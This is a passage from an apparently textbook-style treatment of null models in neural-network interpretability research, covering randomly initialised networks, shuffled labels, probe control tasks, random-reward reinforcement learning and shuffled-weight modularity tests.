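| Seeds against tasks (construction) | Architecture, training procedure and ordinary variation between seeds | Nothing directly, as the reference class supplies the expected ratio | Task |

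## Randomly initialised networks as the null

Comparing a trained network with a randomly initialised one tests the origin claim from the previous chapter. If an analysis gives the same result on both, the result follows from the architecture and the inputs, so it is not evidence that training produced anything. A difference shows that training mattered, but the cause could be the correct answers used in training, regularities in the inputs or just a change in the size of the weights.

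### Saliency maps and sentence encoders

A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly influenced a network's classification of an image. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for a class. Even a convincing map, such as one that highlights the bird in a picture of a bird, might look the same whatever the network had learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on trained weights in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using several image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and recalculated the maps each time. Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the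 same map even after all the trained weights had been replaced. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training.

When methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, their maps still showed the outline of the bird after randomisation, but no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for or against the class. The correlation between old and new maps stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the sign of each pixel's score, but fell to about zero when they kept it. The outline remained because a pixel with a value of zero gives a product of zero whatever the gradient. For the same reason, a white digit on a black background always produces a map shaped like the digit.

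Researchers still use this check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier called HiT and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation.

In 2019, John Wieting and Douwe Kiela built sentence encoders that combined pretrained word vectors through random weights. Surprisingly, these encoders did nearly as well as trained ones on many classification tasks.

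### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with the rule for when it is active, is called a latent. There are often tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model read passages in which a latent is strongly active and write an explanation of it. They then measure how well the explanation predicts where the latent is active.

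In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared four variants of each model and a noise control. A token is a word or part of a word, and its embedding is the vector that represents it at the network's input.

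| Version | Weights after the embedding | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step-0 | Pythia's saved starting weights | Untrained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random draws with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random draws with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random draws with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
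| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

The team trained a separate autoencoder on each version, using 100 million tokens of text and allowing 32 active latents per token. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score an explanation, they showed a language model passages with some tokens marked and asked it whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

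Random variants scored relatively poorly in the smallest model, but the gap between them and the trained variants narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the results for the two overlapped, while the noise control was close to 0.5. Trained and random variants were also broadly closer to each other than to the control on measures of how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the activations.

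The interpretability score was also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. In the one-billion-parameter model, a very small autoencoder with only four active latents per token produced clearly worse reconstructions but had about the same interpretability scores.

The noise control helps to explain why the random variants score well. It has trained weights but no consistent vector for each token, and it scores near chance. The random variants do have consistent vectors, though their weights are mostly untrained. A latent that responds to a single token is easy to describe. In the step-0 model, one latent's strongest examples all contained the word "trainers", and another's contained "Fest". The explanations can also be more abstract than the latents. In a re-randomised model, the language model described one latent as representing people or entities with authority, but the latent was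 active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If a share pᵢ of the activity falls on token i, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. It is 0 if all the activity falls on one token, and 3 if eight tokens share it equally. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random variants it was generally lower and did not show this rise.

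The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Its latents were active on many unrelated tokens, and the explanations predicted their activations badly. In the largest model, only the trained variant had latents that were active on many tokens and well explained. Averaging the interpretability scores hides these latents among the many that respond to one token. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a preliminary measure, since a latent can respond to many tokens without representing anything abstract.

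### Why the scale of the weights matters

The step-0 variant resembled the trained models less than the re-randomised ones did, especially in the total activity of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect the cause is the size of the weights, which may be very different before and after training.

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Suppose a token's embedding has length 1, and each of ten layers adds a vector of length 0.1 in a random direction. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the squared lengths add up to about 1.1, and the embedding accounts for 91% of the total. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 instead, the total is about 11 and the embedding's share is 9%. Although neither network has been trained, an autoencoder would find the token much more easily in the first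 than in the second.

A difference between a trained network and its step-0 version could come from the scale of the weights alone. Comparing the trained network with a re-randomised one that matches the mean and variance of each of its weight matrices largely rules this out. But the re-randomised network keeps the scale that training produced. If a structure appears in the re-randomised network and not at step 0, training may have contributed only by changing the size of the weights.

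Keeping the trained embeddings also narrows the question to whether the later layers add anything to what the embeddings already contain, as in the geography probe described in a later chapter.

### Sentiment and grammar in BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper argues that studies of neural networks have similar problems, and that comparing trained networks with randomly initialised ones removes some of the false discoveries.

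In one test, researchers examined whether BERT, a language model, represents the sentiment of film reviews. They averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe on each layer to tell positive from negative. They repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies.

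Random weights can preserve a lot of information about sentiment. BERT's activations are vectors of 768 numbers, and even an untrained copy assigns each word its own vector. Up to 768 random vectors of this length are almost certain to be linearly independent, so a linear probe could give each of 768 words any chosen score. A probe that gives "wonderful" a high score and "boring" a low one will classify many reviews correctly. Random layers obscure some of this information, but the results show that enough remains for a probe to detect sentiment.

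The test shows that performing better than guessing is not evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew towards the later layers and might have been significant with a larger sample.

The second test used probes that identified the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies, and their advantage was much smaller than over the usual baseline of always guessing the most common part of speech. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information is available from the words themselves, since "the" is always a determiner. A stricter test could use only words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb depending on context.

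### Board games and shared features

The state of a board game is harder to read from individual tokens. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. The models received only lists of moves. The chess move Nf3 puts a knight on f3, but whether the knight is still there 20 moves later depends on the moves played since. In Othello, a single move can change the colour of discs several squares away.

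The researchers wrote programs that check properties such as "there is a knight on f3", so they did not need a language model to judge the latents. For each property, they found the latent with the highest F1 score, which combines precision (how often the property is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the property is present). If a latent is active in 100 positions, 80 of which have a knight on f3, and 160 positions in total have a knight there, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. Coverage is the average of the highest F1 scores across all properties.

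For a second measure, the researchers selected latents with a precision of at least 95% on one set of 1,000 games, then tested how well those latents could reconstruct the whole board on another 1,000. Both measures depend on which properties the researchers thought to include.

Heap and colleagues report that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained chess model than from one with random weights. They suggest that language differs because its concepts are often rare and tied to particular words, so the input already has a structure that autoencoders can find. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. Another possible reason is that a random network can easily pass on the identity of a word but cannot keep track of chess pieces.

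Trained networks also differ from random ones in how their features relate to one another. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents in one model with latents in another that were active on the same tokens. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the two sets of directions matched after a linear transformation. The middle layers of two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, scored 0.70, while random pairings of the same latents scored 0.009.

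Random pairing still uses two trained networks, so it can't show whether the similarity depends on training. Lan and colleagues also compared the trained 70-million-parameter Pythia with a copy in which all weights except the embeddings were random. The similarity was very low, even between corresponding layers.

This result is weaker than it looks. Only about 1% of the pairs passed the team's filters, compared with 10–30% in their main experiments. The autoencoders were also trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion in the main Pythia comparison. Two autoencoders trained this briefly on the same Pythia model with different seeds had an average similarity of only 0.376 between corresponding layers, so some of the mismatch with the random network may come from poor autoencoders. But briefly trained autoencoders on two different trained Pythia models still reached moderately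 high similarity in some layers, so the random weights probably matter too. A closer null for the claim that trained models converge would compare two random networks with each other.

### Comparisons with brain recordings

Neuroscientists compare networks with brains by testing whether a network's activations match brain recordings from people reading the same sentences or viewing the same images. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) cites earlier work in which untrained language models matched the recordings to some extent, and training improved the match across architectures. A match alone therefore does not show that learning language made a network more like a brain. The network and the brain may both be responding to simple properties of the text, such as repeated words.

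Untrained networks do not always align significantly with brain activity. *Topoformer* (2025) examined a version of BERT whose units are arranged in space, as neurons are. The trained model aligned significantly with the two main components of activity in the brain's language network. An untrained version showed some alignment with the first component, but this alignment varied greatly between participants and was not significant. With so much variation, the test might have missed a modest effect.

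The same study also compared the trained model with brain regions involved in movement, where the alignment was much weaker. This control tests whether the match is specific to language regions, which comparing the brain with a random network can't show.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compares vision models, including randomly initialised ones, with brain recordings. It considers the pattern of a model's alignment across brain regions as well as its score for each region. Two networks with the same average score could have very different patterns, so the pattern may distinguish trained networks from random ones when the average does not.

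### A null for the instrument

Comparing a trained network with a randomly initialised one tests whether a result depends on training the network. To test whether the result depends on training the autoencoder, a researcher needs a different control, which keeps the trained network but stops the autoencoder from learning.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built baselines by keeping parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. One baseline froze the encoder and another froze the decoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, let the decoder's directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. They trained the rest of each autoencoder as usual.

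In the main results, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The probing test checks whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. In causal editing, the researchers change latents to alter one fact without altering others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French.

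However, no single baseline achieved all these scores. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Explained variance measures how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
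| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also had the interpretability score closest to that of full training, at 0.88 in the detailed results. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Guessing would give 0.5 on both the interpretability and probing tests.

The soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees from its random start. If r is the starting direction and f is a real feature of the network perpendicular to it, both unit vectors, then 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of coming within the allowed angle of an arbitrary feature by luck. That rules out a close match but not a partial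 one, and the encoder can still freely learn to detect when the feature is present.

They also tried stricter limits. A minimum similarity of 0.95 lowers the largest possible match with a perpendicular feature to about 0.31. Under this limit, explained variance dropped to 0.69 and the causal-editing score to 0.68, while the probing score fell only slightly, to 0.64. The causal-editing result is harder to dismiss because the score stayed close to the fully trained one even though the directions could hardly move.

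Full training was still significantly better in all 30 comparisons, with three runs each, for explained variance, in 21 for probing and in 20 for causal editing. Training the autoencoder therefore has some benefit, but the experiment shows that high scores on these tests are weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own features.

A test with artificial data supports this reading. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

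All the frozen autoencoders received activations from a trained Gemma or Llama model, so their high scores may reflect structure the model learned. To separate the model's influence from the autoencoder's, a researcher could combine both nulls by applying trained and frozen autoencoders to both trained and random networks.

### Whether random networks compute something real

Heap and colleagues object to treating every match with a random network as a failure of the method. A random network still transforms its inputs, and an autoencoder may describe that transformation correctly.

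Suppose that an input x is a combination of a few active features, x = Dz, where z lists the strength of each feature and the columns of D are their directions. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active, but WD now gives their directions. An autoencoder that finds these features has found real structure.

Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data with 512 features through a small random network and measured how many active latents an autoencoder needed to reconstruct the output. The outputs were only slightly easier to reconstruct with few latents when the inputs were made from a few features than when they were pure noise. This suggests that the random network creates some of the apparent structure. They found signs of the same effect with real word vectors, but leave open whether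 the results for transformers come from structure preserved from the input or structure added by the network.

On this view, the "trainers" latent correctly describes the untrained Pythia. The paper was first titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, whereas its current title is a criticism of the metrics. Both titles can be right, because the interpretability score may accurately measure how well an explanation fits a latent without showing that the latent came from training.

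The objection is weaker for saliency maps. Guided Backpropagation is supposed to show why a particular network gave a particular answer. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned about classifying images, so a map that stays the same can't explain the network's answers. A match between the trained and randomised networks means a method has failed if randomisation must have changed what the method is supposed to measure.

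Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's can also underestimate the effect of training. Suppose probes for sentiment reach 80% accuracy on both networks. The random network may preserve the identity of each word, while the trained one has discarded some of that information and learned how words combine. Training would then have changed the information the probe uses without changing its score. A researcher could check for this by testing both probes on phrases like "not bad at all", where the individual words suggest the wrong sentiment.

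## Shuffled labels and random data as the null

A randomly initialised network has had no training, so comparing a trained network with it can't separate the effects of learning a particular task from the effects of training in general. Shuffled-label training separates the two. The researcher reassigns the correct answers at random among the training examples, then trains a new network with the same architecture, inputs, optimiser and schedule. Training still pushes the loss down, and only the relation between inputs and answers is gone, so a structure that forms in both networks did not need that relation.

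A network trained on shuffled labels is still under selection because it must lower its loss. It can do so by memorising which label goes with which example, so structures that help with memorising may be stronger in the null network than in the real one. The shadow run described earlier is a stricter null because it leaves nothing to memorise.

The shuffle must also let some examples get their correct label back by chance, as *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out. Suppose there are ten classes and the researcher makes every label wrong. A picture of a cat then never has the label "cat", so a network that recognises cats can guess the label correctly one time in nine instead of one in ten. Training therefore still rewards the network slightly for recognising cats.

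### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made this null well known in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and on a copy with random labels, using the same training settings for both.

| Network | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
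|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, with about a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels. Networks could also fit labels attached to pure noise, and they started fitting these sooner than random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images may be easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of object. However, AlexNet failed to fit the random labels when they added weight decay.

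According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), the result mattered because it contradicted the classical account, in which a network does well on new images because it can represent only fairly simple patterns. Such a network should have failed to fit random labels. The null networks also reach a low training loss but do no better than guessing on new images, so accuracy above that level shows that a network found some regularity in its task, while a low training loss does not. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that researchers now routinely use random labels to check mathematical bounds on generalisation.

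### What a network learns from the inputs alone

A network that memorises random labels still learns something about its inputs. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, 2020) trained an image network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 different pictures. It learned the second set faster than a new network did, whether the labels in that set were real or random.

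Training tends to enlarge the weights, and that alone can speed up later learning. Maennel and colleagues therefore scaled the weights back to their original overall size before the second stage, and the advantage remained. They also avoided data augmentation, in which a network trains on cropped or altered copies of each image, because the copies share a label and the network could learn from this that the alterations don't matter.

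They traced much of the advantage to the early layers. Small patches of an image vary more in some directions than others, for example because neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together. After training on random labels, the first layer's weights varied along the same principal directions as the patches. The team proved that this happens on average when the inputs are normally distributed. Neither the starting weights nor the random labels favour any direction, so any preferred direction has to come from the inputs.

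If this explanation is right, the same benefit should be achievable without any labels. The team calculated starting weights for three layers of a small network directly from the images. After 100 training steps on real labels, the network's training accuracy was 41%, compared with 31% from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 68% and 58%. The improvement matched that from copying the same three layers from a network trained on random labels.

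The first layer also aligned with the images when the labels were real, probably because a three-by-three-pixel patch contains almost no information about the class. Comparing a trained network only with its random starting weights would correctly show that training had produced the alignment, but it would be wrong to credit the labels. Testing whether a structure depends on regularities in the images requires randomising the images as well.

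With some settings, training on random labels slowed subsequent learning because many neurons in the later layers had become specialised and stopped responding to new images.

### Comparing memorising and generalising networks

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting weights in each of three conditions: true labels, random labels and random pixels. With true labels, the networks largely agreed with one another on new images. With random labels, they agreed on the training images but made confident, conflicting predictions on new ones. This contrast was even sharper with random pixels. Agreement on new inputs between networks with different starting weights is therefore a sign that the task shaped what they learned, at least for networks like these.

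The memorising networks did not store each example separately, however. For the largest part of the experiment, the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed the formula

passes = a + b/n

where n is the number of training examples. For random labels, a was about 35 and b about 75,000. A network would thus need about 59 passes through 3,125 examples but only about 36 through 50,000, even though the extra labels contain no information about the others. The effect also appeared with random pixels when batch size and step size stayed fixed. Attri and Guth do not know what causes it. It means that one can't treat a memorising network as a simple lookup table with no structure of its own.

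Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared how much networks trained on true labels and networks trained on shuffled labels depend on individual units. They switched off more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training data. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on partly or fully shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels. Adding random noise to the units had the same effect on the first two datasets. They proposed that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so damage to any one part is more likely to matter.

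Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 to check that shuffled labels were not the only cause. The five that generalised best withstood the loss of units better than the five that generalised worst. They varied both the learning rate and the random seed to get this range of performance, so the learning rate could have caused part of the difference.

These results complicate ablation tests. Removing a unit from a network trained on true labels may lower accuracy less than removing one from a network trained on shuffled labels, even when the unit in the true-label network is useful. A researcher using this null has to decide in advance which direction of difference would support the claim.

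### Shuffled labels as a check on saliency maps

Adebayo and colleagues, whose tests with random weights appear in the previous chapter, also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. They compared saliency maps from these networks with those from networks trained on true labels, using the same test images. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. Maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value changed mainly in sign, and the outline of the digit remained visible.

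An image with one digit on a blank background is a poor test of a saliency map, because the map has little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight a different object for each network, and the maps from both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation did. The earlier failure of Guided Backpropagation therefore depended partly on the choice of images.

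Training the comparison network on a different real task is also a useful alternative to shuffling labels. Both it and the network being tested then learn rules that work on new images, so differences between generalising and memorising do not confound the comparison.

### Control tasks for probes

Researchers can also leave the network alone and randomise the labels of the probe. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may score well by memorising a label for each word instead of reading grammatical information from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. For a part-of-speech probe, they gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data. If "run" gets the tag for a determiner, it keeps that tag wherever it occurs. They then trained a probe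 of the same design on these tags and calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The only way to do well on the control task is to identify each word and remember its tag. If 95% of the words in the test text also occurred in the training text, even a perfect memoriser would score only about 95%, plus a few correct guesses on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. The control accuracy in the last row follows from the other two figures.

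| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | First | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first two probes have almost the same accuracy on real tags, but the larger one can learn arbitrary tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. A similar probe for grammatical links between words scored slightly higher on its control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

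The comparison of layers is harder to interpret. The second layer has lower accuracy but higher selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make words easier to identify. If so, control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same problem with a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, although other tests in the same study suggested it was the best. If the probe alone had learned the random tags, it should have learned them from any network's activations.

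Another objection is that the control task does not resemble language. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so a probe that ignores context loses accuracy only on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot gets a longer code, so researchers don't need a control task to tune the probe's size.

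Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and have adapted them to newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position, much as the tumour studies moved mutations only to sites with the same neighbouring letters. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

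*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes a property. It may be such a sign, but it does not show where the information came from. In the earlier invented example, a probe for singular and plural subjects reached 90% accuracy, and shuffling the network's training labels lowered this by only one point. Suppose the same probe scored only 55% on a control task. Its selectivity would be 35 points, so the probe's own capacity to fit labels would not fully explain its accuracy. Yet the correct review labels would still have contributed almost nothing. Shuffling the probe's labels tests only the probe, so testing the task's influence on the network requires shuffling the network's training labels.

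### Negative weights and inactive neurons on random data

In some cases, a regularity persists after a researcher randomises all the training data, including the labels. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Before training, about half of a layer's outputs are zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a trained language model called T5, only 2.7% of these outputs were above zero on average. This could look like an efficient code that the model had learned from language.

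Li and colleagues tested three possible causes of low activity by training an image transformer on altered data. One experiment used random labels to remove the information in the answers, and another used random pixels to remove the structure of the images. The third randomised both and never repeated an example, so the network could not memorise the data. In the first two experiments, fewer than 10% of the outputs in each layer were active. In the third, the share was higher in some middle layers, at between 10% and 20%, but still far below the 50% active before training. Low activity therefore does not require a learnable task, although the data affect how low it goes and in which layers.

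Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, trace the effect to a drift of the weights towards negative values early in training. A single neuron shows why. Let a be its positive output, v the weight that connects it to the network's output, and y the target. If the loss is ½(va − y)², its derivative with respect to a is

v(va − y) = v²a − vy

Before training, v is random, averages zero and is independent of y. The term vy therefore averages zero, while v²a is positive on average. For example, if a is 1, y is 3 and v is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the derivative is either −2 or 4, with an average of 1. Gradient descent thus tends to lower the neuron's output at first, whatever the target. After the first layer, neurons receive only zero or positive inputs, so lowering their outputs means lowering their incoming weights.

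Shvetsov and colleagues trained a five-layer network on inputs and targets drawn independently from a normal distribution. The weights drifted negative in the later layers but not in the first, whose inputs can have either sign. A weaker drift occurred with two smoother alternatives to ReLU.

Their random-data experiment used only this simple type of network. On real data, they found that typically 60–80% of the inputs to the activation functions were negative. The share reached 89% in a small language model but was only about 43% in an image network with batch normalisation, which subtracts the average from these inputs. Subtracting the average disrupts the drift, so the effect depends on the architecture.

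Training on random data still puts pressure on a network to lower its loss, and this pressure makes most of the weights negative. Mostly negative weights are therefore not evidence that a network has adapted to its task. A null that also removed this pressure would make the drift toward negative weights look like a product of selection.

### Random rewards in language models

For language models, the closest recent equivalent is reinforcement learning with random rewards. In the Qwen result described earlier, from *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised a mathematics score about three-quarters as much as correct ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute this mainly to the model having seen the benchmark before. When they repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training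 unstable and gave no reliable improvement.

The starting score was also misleadingly low because the Qwen model did worse when its questions came in a standard chat format that it had not been trained on. Much of its apparent gain only brought it back to its score without that format.

Prior exposure to the benchmark may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports such gains in Llama and QwQ models too, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports them for OLMo-2 on newly generated problems. *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and training settings.

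In one OLMo-2 experiment, researchers replaced every mathematics question with random tokens and gave random rewards. The model's accuracy on real problems started at 20.5%. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The rewards were equally uninformative in both conditions, so the instruction must have supplied something that training could use. Removing the task completely would require randomising the whole prompt as well as the rewards.

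The 68.5% is also a maximum, and picking the best run by its accuracy uses the correct answers, which training with random rewards did not. In another OLMo-2 experiment, the best run in one set of 16 rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A fair test compares a run with correct rewards to the full spread of random-reward runs. If correct rewards made no difference, a single run with them would beat all 32 random-reward runs only about 3% of the time.

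## Shuffled weights, random circuits and random walks as the null

The nulls in the previous two chapters replace a network's weights or the data it learns from. Researchers may instead claim that a single trained network's neurons form groups, that certain components do a particular job, or that its weights took a meaningful path during training. They can test these claims without retraining, using nulls built from the network itself by shuffling its weights, picking components at random or replacing its training steps with random ones.

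### Shuffled weights and groups of neurons

A network is modular if its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. To measure this, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats neurons as the nodes of a graph and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. A clustering program divides the neurons into groups. For each group, let vol be the total connection strength of its neurons, added up neuron by neuron, and let cut be the part that leads outside the group. The normalised cut, or n-cut, is the sum over all groups:

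n-cut = cut₁/vol₁ + cut₂/vol₂ + …

With four groups, n-cut is 0 if no connection leaves its group and 4 if every connection does. Dividing it by four gives the average share of a group's connection strength that goes to other groups.

The researchers trained small image classifiers and then pruned the smallest weights until 90% were gone. Untrained networks had n-cuts of 2.3 to 2.45, and the pruned ones were mostly near 2. Pruning alone could explain this, because a network with few connections is easier to divide. The researchers therefore made 320 copies of each trained network and shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps every value, including the zeros, but destroys the pattern of which neurons they connect.

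| Training data | Networks more modular than all 320 shuffles | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Random pixels and labels, memorised | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Random pixels and labels, not learned | 0 of 10 | 2.09 | 2.08 |

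If the null were right, a network would be more modular than all 320 of its shuffles about once in 321 times. The Fashion-MNIST result is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the effect is small, with 47% of a group's connection strength leading outside it, compared with 50% after shuffling. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than all their shuffles. A one-sided test for high modularity would not reject the null for these five, although their weights were clearly not arranged at random.

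The last two rows show that networks that memorised random labels became as modular as those that learned to recognise clothing, while networks that failed to learn did not. The researchers conclude that learning combined with pruning "selects for modularity". These results support the claim that training produced the groups, but not the claim that a real regularity in the task produced them.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the 2020 paper, extended the test to large image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. These were reliably more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but mid-sized CIFAR-10 classifiers were usually no more modular than their shuffled copies.

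The follow-up also has some evidence that the task matters. The team trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name that digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so processing each half separately was useful. Networks trained on the second version were more modular relative to their shuffles, though not in absolute terms.

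Shuffling within a layer does not preserve each neuron's total connection strength. Pruning may leave some neurons with only one or two connections. Grouping such a neuron with the neurons it connects to lowers the n-cut, even if the network has no larger groups. The 2020 study partly dealt with this by shuffling only the non-zero weights, so that each neuron kept its number of connections. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks it shows were still more modular than the networks produced by this stricter shuffle.

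The choice of null can decide the result. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), networks wired like a real nervous system seemed to have an advantage over randomly wired ones. The advantage disappeared when the random networks preserved each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, as the shuffled biological networks in an earlier chapter did.

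### Random matrices

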